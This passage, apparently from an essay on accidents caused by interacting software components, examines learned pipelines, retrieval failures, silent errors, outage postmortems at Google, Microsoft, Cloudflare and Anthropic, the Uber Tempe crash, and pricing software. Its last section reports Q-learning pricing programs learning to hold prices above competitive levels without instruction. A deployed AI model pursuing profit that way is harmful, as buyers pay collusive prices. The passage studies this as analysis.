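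### A better first stage and a worse result

Suppose a post office sorts envelopes with two networks. The first reads the first digit of the postcode, and the second picks the bin. Of 1,000 envelopes, 100 have a barred seven as that digit, and the original reader misreads all of these as the letter F. It also misreads 10 of the other 900 digits. Because no digit is an F, the second network has learned to treat F as a seven.

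A new reader recognises 60 of the barred sevens and misreads the other 40 as ones. On the remaining 900 envelopes, it does exactly as well as the old reader.

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 890 | 950 |
| Misread sevens that still reach the right bin | 100 | 0 |
| Envelopes in the right bin | 990 | 950 |

The reader's accuracy has risen from 89 to 95 per cent, while the accuracy of the whole system has fallen from 99 to 95 per cent. The old reader made more mistakes, but the second network could correct most of them. Retraining that network for the new reader wouldn't help. If about 90 of the envelopes have a real one, a "1" from the new reader is still more likely to be a one than a seven, so the network can do no better than accept it.

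The new reader would have done the same damage if a programmer had written "F means seven" as an explicit rule, so this problem isn't unique to learning. But anyone who read the code would have seen the rule and might have wondered how the new reader would affect it. In either case, the post office could have found the problem by running both stages on the same thousand envelopes before installing the new reader.

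### What happened when people fixed the captions

Nushi and colleagues looked for this effect in the captioning system. Instead of building better components, they paid online workers to correct each component's output by hand for 1,000 images. They fed the corrections back into the system and had workers rate the resulting captions:

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
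| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the detector's list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the detector's list | 57.1% |
| Both objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, both alone and on top of the object corrections. This was partly because the language model sometimes couldn't fit a correct activity into a sensible sentence and produced things like "A woman holding an office". But the drops were seven and eleven images out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

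The individual cases are more convincing. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the system's caption put the bear on top of a computer that wasn't there. After workers corrected the detector's list, the new caption included a nonexistent person, because the language model rated a bear wearing glasses as unlikely and added someone to wear them.

On average, though, the gains from separate corrections nearly added up to the gain from combining them. Correcting the detector, the language model and the reranker separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all three together gained 29.1. Gains and losses on individual images may have cancelled out in these averages. Still, if changing anything really changed everything, the separate results would not have predicted the combined one so closely.

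### Self-defeating improvements

Wu and colleagues studied a harder case, in which engineers retrain the later components after changing an earlier one. They call an improvement self-defeating if the new component scores better on its own test but a later component does worse even after retraining.

Their example is a system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras side by side. Its first stage estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. Wu and colleagues trained one version of this stage to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. They judged both by disparity, where the second version had the lower average error, 1.21 against 1.28. They then trained two types of detector on the output of each version, and tested what the detectors could do with the true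 disparities. Higher scores are better:

| First stage | Cars, Point-RCNN | Cars, Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.91 | 33.64 | 34.42 | 43.02 |
| Improved | 38.75 | 32.78 | 27.64 | 43.10 |
| True disparities | 68.06 | 55.46 | 55.19 | 62.16 |

The improved first stage made three of the four detectors worse and left the other about the same.

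For cars, the likely cause is that the test of the first stage measured the wrong thing. Suppose distance in metres is 400 divided by disparity in pixels. An object 10 metres away then has a disparity of 40 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel puts the near object about 26 centimetres too far away and the distant one about 7 metres too far. The improved version was more accurate for nearby points and less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away. A conventional program tuned to the same test could have had the same problem.

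The pedestrian result is more specific to learning. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved version was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, which apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the improved version helped both detectors, raising one from 30.53 to 34.20 and the other from 44.10 to 46.14. Noisier shapes for distant pedestrians wouldn't have worsened a hand-written rule for recognising nearby ones.

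The last row of the table shows that true disparities would have raised every score by far more than the improved version lowered any of them. Wu and colleagues also say that improving one model often improves the models that depend on it, though nothing guarantees this.

### Later results with language models

Many newer systems pair a language model with a retriever, a component that searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the question. A better retriever doesn't always lead to better answers.

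*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype that answers medical questions for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and runs entirely on a phone. Switching to a better retriever raised the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 0.270 to 0.396. The share of key facts that appeared in the answers barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.126, and was 0.178 with no retrieved passages. Ren then rewrote the prompt, which improved the answers a lot, but the system still did best without retrieval. The better retriever had therefore improved a part of the system that was making the answers slightly worse.

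Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *The Distracting Effect*. If someone asks when Abraham Lincoln was born, a passage giving his son's date of birth is irrelevant but looks helpful. They measured how distracting such a passage is by the probability that a language model answers from it instead of declining. Irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers were more distracting than those from weaker ones. Passages that mislead a good retriever apparently tend to mislead the language model as well. Stronger retrievers aren't necessarily worse overall, since they should also return fewer irrelevant passages.

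Even good retrieved passages can lead a model to answer wrongly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion weights lost 41.6 points, even with perfect retrieval, on questions it had answered correctly without help. That figure overstates the harm, because the score on those questions started at 100 per cent and could not rise. Across all questions, perfect retrieval raised the score by 4.2 points, while ordinary retrieval lowered it by 3.0.

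Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found more encouraging results in systems that make several calls to language models. Improving one stage often improved the whole system, and they used this to choose a model for each stage. Their choices beat using the same model throughout by 5 to 70 per cent. They concede that their assumptions don't always hold, but their method also uses the system's overall score, so it can avoid some upgrades that would make the whole system worse.

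Improving a learned component usually seems to help, but sometimes it doesn't. Improvements to conventional software can backfire too, as Amazon's extra copies of the DNS Enactor did. None of these experiments measured how often upgrading a conventional component makes things worse, so they don't show how much of the problem is due to learning.

### Thousands of inputs at once

A network that takes in an X-ray image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, any of which may affect the output. Kuhn and colleagues found that six or fewer conditions together were enough to trigger each of the recorded failures they examined in conventional software, but nothing suggests that this limit applies to such a network.

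If each of the million inputs were either on or off, about two dozen tests would be enough to cover every possible setting of every pair. But the test images would look like static, and a network that handled them well could still miss a tumour, because a tumour appears as a pattern across many pixels.

Software can have a large number of inputs and still be predictable. A checksum, which is a number that a program calculates from a file to detect damage, depends on every bit of the file. Programmers trust checksums because they can state exactly what the right answer is. The X-ray network is a problem because it has a million inputs and no exact statement of the right answer.

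In Ren's prototype, a small difference in wording passed through two learned components, a retriever and a language model, and made the answer less useful. Ren asked about the same pregnant patient twice, once describing her as having "severe nausea" and once using the more precise medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", as a nurse might. The first answer named suitable drugs, but the second said only that "an antiemetic" (a drug against nausea) would be given. For the medical term, the retriever had returned a definition and a study exercise instead of the section on treatment, and the language model relied on that text.

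Conventional keyword search is sensitive to wording too, and probably more so, because it can't match a synonym unless somebody has listed it. But an engineer can look up which synonyms are on the list.

### Wrong answers that look right

A guide to running machine-learning systems from the technical publisher O'Reilly says that the systems that train models break for all the usual reasons, such as missing data, bugs and hardware faults, and that the resulting models can also fail silently. If an online shop accidentally leaves its foreign customers out of the training data, training still finishes and the model still recommends products, but its recommendations for those customers are worse.

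Silent failures are harmful because they can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a fault makes 1 per cent of a component's outputs wrong, and the component produces 1,000 outputs a day. If the fault triggers an alarm and engineers fix it within an hour, there will probably be at most one wrong output. If nobody notices for a month, there will be about 300.

Many of the conventional accidents were silent in this sense, including those involving the Therac-25's low dose readings and the zero from Google's monitoring program. A wrong value that the next part accepts as valid may be the most common factor in interaction accidents in any kind of software.

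One possible advantage of learned components is that many produce a score indicating how good a match or an answer is. However, these scores can be poor guides. Ren tested whether the retriever's similarity score could be used to discard bad passages. Given one relevant and one irrelevant passage, the score ranked the relevant one higher 72 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a common rule of thumb is to require about 80. The strictest cutoff discarded more than three-quarters of the fully useful passages, and most of the passages it kept still weren't fully useful.

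Amiraz and colleagues found a similar problem in the language models themselves. When given an irrelevant passage and told to decline if it didn't contain the answer, the models tended to be either nearly certain to decline or nearly certain to answer. A program that looked for mistakes only where the model was unsure whether to answer would miss many of them.

All this suggests that learned components fail silently more often than conventional ones, but nobody seems to have measured both rates. A conventional program stops on some errors, and its programmers can add a check wherever they know what the right answer should look like.

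### One model behind many products

Wu and colleagues note that hundreds or even thousands of other models may depend on a single model, and that some of these shared models belong to cloud providers, whose customers can't change them. Providers can change these models, sometimes without telling anyone.

Yang and colleagues measured the effects of such updates using three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, 2024 models that newer ones have long since surpassed. They checked 60 requirements across three tasks, such as giving travel advice. Results mostly stayed stable or improved, but they got worse in 22.9 per cent of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't mention. One GPT-4o update made the output 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim. That change is hardly dangerous, but it might have broken a program that extracted headings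 from the text, even though nobody had changed the program or the prompt.

Sharing a model makes failures happen together, but it doesn't necessarily make them more common. Suppose 1,000 clinics see the same unusual kind of case on the same day, and any given model has a 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If each clinic has its own independent model, about ten clinics will get it wrong. If they all share one model, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them will get it wrong and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will.

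Conventional software has the same weakness, as Ariane 5's identical guidance units and the DynamoDB outage showed. Those failures were obvious, but a thousand clinics with the same wrong reading might take much longer to notice the error.

### How learning could prevent interaction accidents

Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents involve flawed requirements, often incomplete ones. A conventional program satisfies an unwritten requirement only by luck. Yang and colleagues found that in 41.1 per cent of cases, language models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The models were worst at requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. This weakness matters because accidents often happen in unusual situations. Even so, the models satisfy unstated requirements more often than conventional software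 does.

Learned components can also tolerate bad inputs. In the captioning system, more than half of the objects on the detector's lists were wrong, yet 57.8 per cent of the captions were satisfactory. By contrast, when HDFS reported a file size of −1, Spark's check failed and the whole job stopped.

Ariane 5's guidance unit halted on an unexpectedly large number. A neural network normally wouldn't. It would multiply the number by its weights and return something, which would have been much better on Ariane 5. But programmers can also write conventional software that carries on, and carrying on is not always safer, as the Mars Polar Lander showed. Stopping is better when there is a safe way to stop, as there is for a radiotherapy machine but not for a rocket in flight.

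Engineers can also put ordinary checks around a learned component. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each propose a different speed. Kästner and colleagues describe a simple rule that always picks the lowest, which works whether the proposals come from networks or from hand-written code. A limit on the output would stop a network from setting a massive radiation dose. Such checks can't catch a wrong answer that is within the limits, such as a detector reporting that the road is clear when a pedestrian is on it.

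Checks help conventional software too. If a learned component has 12 interaction accidents per million uses and a conventional one has 9, a check that prevents 80 per cent of both lowers the rates to 2.4 and 1.8. The difference shrinks from 3 to 0.6, but the learned component still has a third more accidents.

The most ambitious possibility is to replace many interacting hand-written rules. Fifty rules for controlling a building's heaters, fans and windows have 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and the programmers may not know how warm air moves between rooms. Kästner and colleagues suggest that a thermostat could learn how the devices affect one another, so that nobody would have to foresee every conflict. They add that the reranker in the captioning system may already do something similar, by learning to discount certain mistakes from the earlier stages. But such a component can learn only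 from combinations in its training data, so a rare one may still cause trouble.

Developers can go further and merge the learned components. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, contains 18 models, which makes 153 pairs that could interact. Other researchers have trained a single network to compute the steering angle directly from sensor data, so there are no interfaces between models where assumptions could clash. But *Specifications* (2024) gives practical reasons to keep components separate, including that they are easier to debug and that a calculator does arithmetic better than any language model. Merging also removes the interfaces where an engineer could have added checks.

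## What do the failure records of systems with learned components show?

Most recorded failures of systems with learned components come from the ordinary software and hardware around the model. These records probably undercount the model's own failures, because companies mainly record outages, and a model that returns wrong answers usually keeps running. A learned component can also make an ordinary fault much harder to find, and a list of root causes doesn't show this.

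### One pipeline at Google

The longest record comes from Google. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of programs that gathers data, repeatedly trains a model on it, and delivers each new version to the products that use it. They sorted the outages by whether they were specific to machine learning and whether they came from spreading the work over many machines. Most were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with spreading the work.

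In her 2021 slides, *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon classified 30 per cent of the outages in 15 years of postmortems as "inherent to ML" and 40 per cent as "inherent to distributed systems". Chip Huyen's textbook *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) says the sample contained 96 outages, 60 of which had causes not directly related to machine learning. The other 36 are 37.5 per cent of the sample, so the two accounts seem to define ML-related outages slightly differently.

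The machine-learning outages (30 per cent) and the distributed ones (40 per cent) may overlap. If one machine stops sending its share of the data and the model trains on the rest, the outage arguably belongs in both groups. The share of outages in neither group is therefore between 30 per cent, if there was no overlap, and 60 per cent, if every machine-learning outage was also a distributed one.

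Sorting the outages also takes judgement. In *SRE for ML*, Underwood (2021) says one problem his team faced at Google was telling whether a drop in a model's quality came from the infrastructure or from the model and its data. McGlohon lists unexpected interactions between systems, overload and badly checked releases among the things that usually go wrong, but she doesn't say what share of failures each accounts for.

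The outages behind these figures date from before 2020, when few companies offered large language models to the public. The figures show which kind of engineer had to fix each fault, but not whether the fault would have existed without a learned component. Replacing the model with a hand-written formula for ranking search results would have removed many of the "non-ML" outages too, because a formula doesn't need a pipeline to retrain it every day.

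### Language models as cloud services

More recent evidence comes from Microsoft. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in services built on models such as GPT-4 with incidents in the company's other cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
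| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long for generative AI (the paper gives 1.83 elsewhere). The data can't be used to compare how often the services failed, because the researchers deliberately collected the same number of incidents from each group.

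Some of the gap probably comes from the services being new, since 45.9 per cent of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview. For newness alone to raise the overall share of incidents reported by people to 38.3 per cent, people would have had to report about 67 per cent of incidents in the unfinished services, which is possible but high. This rough estimate assumes that incidents were split between finished and unfinished services in the same proportion as the services themselves, and that people reported 13.7 per cent of incidents in the finished ones, as elsewhere at Microsoft. Another likely reason is that Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of service, and these don't detect bad answers.

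For severe incidents with a detailed explanation, Chen and colleagues also sorted the causes:

| Root cause | Share of generative-AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips | 27.2% |
| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Bugs in code | 21.5% |
| Customers using the service incorrectly | 14.1% |
| Operators' mistakes | 12.7% |

None of the five categories is a fault in the model itself, although invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5 per cent of the incidents. Some of that output had an ordinary cause, such as faulty chips that made models produce gibberish. But the engineers had no obvious category for bad answers that resulted only from what a model had learned.

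The second Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a system that runs models for customers. About 60 per cent began in the inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs it. Another 20 per cent came from infrastructure, 16 per cent from the way engineers had configured a model, and 4 per cent from operations. Monitors caught about 74 per cent of the incidents, compared with 61.7 per cent in the earlier study. The two studies covered different services, so the higher figure may not mean that monitoring improved.

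Timeouts were the largest group of engine failures, and one kind was clearly an interaction failure. The program that received customers' requests timed out on long ones and returned an error, while the engine behind it was still working and later finished successfully. Each part worked as intended, but the program's time limit was shorter than the time the engine needed. Engineers fixed this partly by having the engine send its answer piece by piece, which kept the connection open. At one customer, timeout errors fell from 2.72 to 0.47 per cent of requests.

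The model contributed to this because it was slow and took much longer on some requests than on others. Any heavy calculation can have the same problem, and a weather simulation behind the same front end would also have timed out.

Outsiders can study only what providers publish. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every report on the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident was about an hour for each of the eight services. This isn't directly comparable with the median of 106 minutes that Tang and colleagues found for cross-system failures in ordinary clouds, because the status pages include minor incidents and Tang's sample contained only those serious enough for a published report. The Microsoft study is therefore better evidence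 on repair times, and it found that the AI services took longer to repair.

Chu and colleagues also found that services from one provider tend to fail together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day over 80 per cent of the time. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that several Claude models returned errors at once in August 2026. Only 6.15 per cent of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues analysed came with a postmortem, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the incidents were interaction failures.

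### Cloudflare: a file with too many entries

A detailed account of a particular failure can sometimes show what a learned component contributed to it, which percentages like these can't. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and screens it for attacks. It does this partly with a learned bot detector, which scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Cloudflare regularly sends all its machines a new file listing the detector's inputs, which are called features.

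On 18 November 2025, that file took down much of the network. The account by the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, and later analyses give these steps:

1. Engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. The query that compiled the feature file could now read a second copy of the data, so it returned duplicate entries.
3. The file grew past 200 features. The bot-detection software reserved memory for exactly 200 to save time, and would not run with more. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software engineering, notes that the limit had seemed generous, since the detector used only about 60.
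4. Cloudflare's system sent the file to every machine. The program that handles web traffic had no way to deal with the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages.

The published numbers aren't quite consistent. Prince writes, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that the file doubled in size, but doubling from about 60 features would give only about 120, which is within the limit. ThousandEyes (2025), an internet monitoring company, describes growth from about 60 features to more than 200, which does explain the crash.

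This is the same kind of interaction accident as Ariane 5. A number exceeded a fixed limit in ordinary code, and the spare machines failed along with the rest.

The traffic program would have crashed no matter how well or badly the detector was trained. A conventional bot filter that loaded hand-written rules into a fixed amount of memory could have failed in the same way. At most, the learned detector made the accident more likely because it needed regular data from other systems, but a list of known bots also needs frequent updates.

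Cloudflare had another significant outage on 5 December 2025, lasting about 25 minutes. It traced this outage to configuration changes, not to the detector's file. Its engineers had made the changes in response to a security flaw in some widely used web software.

Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic program, which didn't crash on 18 November but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked visitors with low scores would have turned away real people, with no Cloudflare error page to show that anything was wrong. The same bad file therefore caused an obvious failure in one version of the conventional software and a silent one in the other.

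### Anthropic: three bugs and a month of complaints

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate bugs, none of them in the model's weights.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced the load between servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing.

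The second bug came from a faulty setting on some servers, which occasionally made very unlikely words probable. A few people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third bug, which has the longest history, came from mixing number formats. To produce text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random, usually from the likelier ones. Some steps of that calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. In the 16-bit format Anthropic used, 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same value, but in 32 bits they stay different, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. When that happened, the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the list of candidates.

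Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. Removing it exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Until then, nobody had known that the workaround was hiding this fault, much as the Therac-20's interlocks had hidden its editing bug.

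All three bugs were of a kind found in conventional software, but the learned component delayed the fixes. Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Amazon's engineers found the source of the DynamoDB outage in 50 minutes, because programs that requested an address got nothing back. Claude, by contrast, still returned answers, and there was no specification to compare them with. It also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests missed the decline. Privacy rules also limited which user conversations engineers could read.

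Some arithmetic shows why the early stage was so hard to see. Suppose that users would normally find 10 per cent of answers unsatisfactory, and 20 per cent of answers from the wrong servers (both invented figures):

| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Unsatisfactory answers overall | Graded answers needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00% | – |
| 0.8% | 10.08% | about 560,000 |
| 16% | 11.60% | about 1,400 |

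The last column gives the number of answers needed for the rise to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for telling a real change from chance. When 0.8 per cent of requests were affected, almost no practical amount of grading would have revealed the problem, but by the end of August a modest sample would have been enough. A 0.8 per cent fault in a conventional program would be much easier to catch if each wrong output broke a written rule, because an engineer could count the violations directly.

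In spring 2026, Anthropic traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, a programming tool built on Claude, to three changes in the product around the model (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). One change was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, after an hour's pause. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug repeated this on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. The fault was in conventional code, though Claude Code falls outside the comparison here because it acts on its own.

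### Tempe: a label that kept changing

The learned component played a larger part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car running the company's own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

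The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so she was some 110 metres away. At the hardest braking Uber's system allowed, 7 metres per second squared, the car needed only about 28 metres to stop once the brakes were fully on. The system used up the time as follows:

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
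|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

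A tracker calculates an object's speed and direction by comparing its positions at different times. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever an object's classification changed, and treated it as a new object. With only one position, the software could not calculate a speed, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a history, it applied a different rule and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, but Herzberg was walking across the lane.

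The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did nothing for a second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system was designed to warn the human operator and slow the car gently. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

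The classifier gave wrong labels and kept changing them, which a perfect classifier would not have done. (The NTSB doesn't describe how the classifier worked, but developers normally train such components on data.) But the labels contributed to the crash through two fixed rules and a fixed delay. The sensors had been following an object in the road for more than four seconds, and a tracker that kept the object's earlier positions could have detected it moving towards the car's lane, regardless of its label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and removed the delay.

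A classifier made of hand-written rules might have changed its classification just as often, since a person behind a bicycle in the dark is an odd shape, but we can't tell from the NTSB report. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with an automatic emergency brake that Uber switched off in self-driving mode. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the accident, that brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results are good evidence against Uber's design, but they don't show whether learning was at fault, because an emergency brake also has to recognise obstacles and may use a trained component to do it.

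Perrow might not have counted the Tempe crash as a normal accident, just as he didn't count Chernobyl, because the NTSB gave the distracted operator as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture. But it fairly clearly qualifies under the broader definition of an interaction accident. Resetting an object's tracking history when its label changes makes sense if a new label usually means a new object, and delaying braking makes sense if false alarms are common and the operator is watching the road. The designers evidently hadn't worked out what would happen if the system kept changing its label for a person.

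### Wrong answers that nobody logged

If Herzberg had crossed a few seconds earlier, the same unstable labels would probably not have appeared in any accident record. Unrecorded failures like this are the biggest gap in the evidence. A wrong output enters an outage record only if somebody notices it, connects it to the component and reports it, and each of these steps is less likely when the component is learned.

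The gap is clearest in the newer Microsoft study, where all 156 incidents came with an error code, the number a web service returns when a request fails. A request that gets a wrong answer from a model still returns the code for success, so a fault that made thousands of answers wrong without causing any errors would not have been among the 156. Chen and colleagues did include invalid outputs, but they note that users often had to report them. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, had already warned from his experience at Google that "many incidents are detected first in public".

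Checking a model's answers automatically is possible but difficult. Chen and colleagues list three methods: asking the model to judge its own answer, training a second model on examples labelled by people, and asking the same question several times to see if the answers agree. They considered none of them cheap enough or fully effective. Repeating the question also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

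An invented example shows how badly a comparison could go wrong if it relied on such records. Suppose a learned component replaces a conventional one for the same job and the same amount of use. Engineers record every failure that causes an error, but only one in ten of those that don't:

| | Conventional | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that cause an error | 80 | 40 |
| Silent failures | 20 | 100 |
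| All failures | 100 | 140 |
| Failures on record | 82 | 50 |

The learned component fails 40 per cent more often but has 39 per cent fewer failures on record. This bias runs opposite to the extra publicity that neural network failures attract, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Anthropic responded to its own bugs by starting to test answers continuously on the systems that serve real users. If companies published such results alongside their outages, researchers could count at least some of the wrong answers that no one reported.

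## What happens when the same job is done with and without learning?

Studies of pricing software show that fixed rules and learned programs can both push prices above the competitive level. They don't show that learned programs do so more often, but a learned program can do it without anyone having written a rule for it, which makes the cause harder to find.

Failure records can't show how much learning adds, because the learned components in them mostly do different jobs from the conventional programs. Pricing comes closer than most jobs to a comparison where only the kind of software changes, since sellers variously use fixed rules, trained programs or their own judgement, and researchers can observe the prices directly.

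Harm here means that buyers pay more than they would under competition. In a simulated market that several of the studies share, each unit costs the seller 1. If two sellers each choose the best price against the other in a single round, they charge 1.47. One owner of both firms would charge 1.92, the monopoly price. If two pricing programs hold the price near 1.92 and nobody planned it, this counts as an interaction accident. (Economists call such programs "agents", but these ones only return a price when called.)

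Sellers can also keep prices high on purpose without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Because people do it too, Werner argues in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* that pricing algorithms need to be judged against a suitable baseline, and uses human sellers as that baseline. To isolate the effect of learning, the algorithms have to be compared with software that follows fixed rules.

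### Prices set by fixed rules

Fixed rules are still far more common in online shops than learned pricing. On Amazon, these rules seem to have lowered prices at first. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who began using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93 per cent, and that prices in their markets fell by 9.67 per cent.

The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price to encourage competitors to raise theirs. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted one, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. If the earlier fall and this rise happened in the same market, a $20 product would drop to $18.07 and then rise to $20.13. Musolff's model predicts a worse result for buyers, with the average price over each cycle reaching the monopoly price, but such cycles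 were still fairly rare.

Designers wrote resetting rules to get competitors to raise prices, so these rules aren't accidents. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) describe a less deliberate way that prices can rise. They noticed that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. A 2019 version of their paper uses hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five such retailers. In their model, even very simple rules can raise prices without collusion.

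In an invented example, one shop changes its prices once a week, and its rival's program always responds within the hour by going 2 per cent lower. The slow shop gains almost nothing by cutting its price, because it will be the cheaper shop for less than an hour. It therefore keeps its price high, and the rival stays 2 per cent below it. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, notes that the features behind this effect are standard and already in use at Amazon and Walmart.

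In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested fixed pricing rules in a laboratory. Two sellers offer the same product at a whole-number price from 2 to 10, and the cheaper one makes the sale. Participants use a dashboard to program the pricing, choosing a starting price, a rule for when they made the last sale and a rule for when they didn't. The two programs then compete for 50 rounds, taking turns to change their prices.

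Suppose both programs start at 10 and always match the other's price. The prices stay at 10, so the sellers share the sales and each earns 5 a round on average. If each program instead undercuts the other by 1, they reach the lowest price of 2 after nine moves, and each seller then earns 1 a round. The dashboard allows 67,068 different programs, and Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated the profits for every pairing. They found that two sellers could hold the price at any level from 2 to 10 with neither able to gain by switching programs.

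Most of the changes to the dashboard raised prices. Average prices were highest when participants were offered a ready-made "tit-for-tat" rule. Advice from a language model didn't raise prices any further. So a pair of short, readable rules can produce steady high prices, and the design of a web form can make people more likely to choose them.

### Two programs that learn from their profits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replaced the written rules with Q-learning, in which a program starts with no strategy and learns by trial and error. They put two such programs in a simulated market, where each chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

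Each program keeps a table. It has a row for every pair of prices the two sellers might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price the program could charge now, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. A cell holds an estimate of all the profit, now and later, that would follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

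new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Calvano and colleagues mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.3, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

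The programs also have to try prices that look bad, because otherwise they would never update most of the table. At first they choose every price at random, then do so less and less often. With the main settings, about 67 per cent of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and under 2 per cent after a million.

Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Once their strategies had stopped changing, Calvano and colleagues measured the "profit gain":

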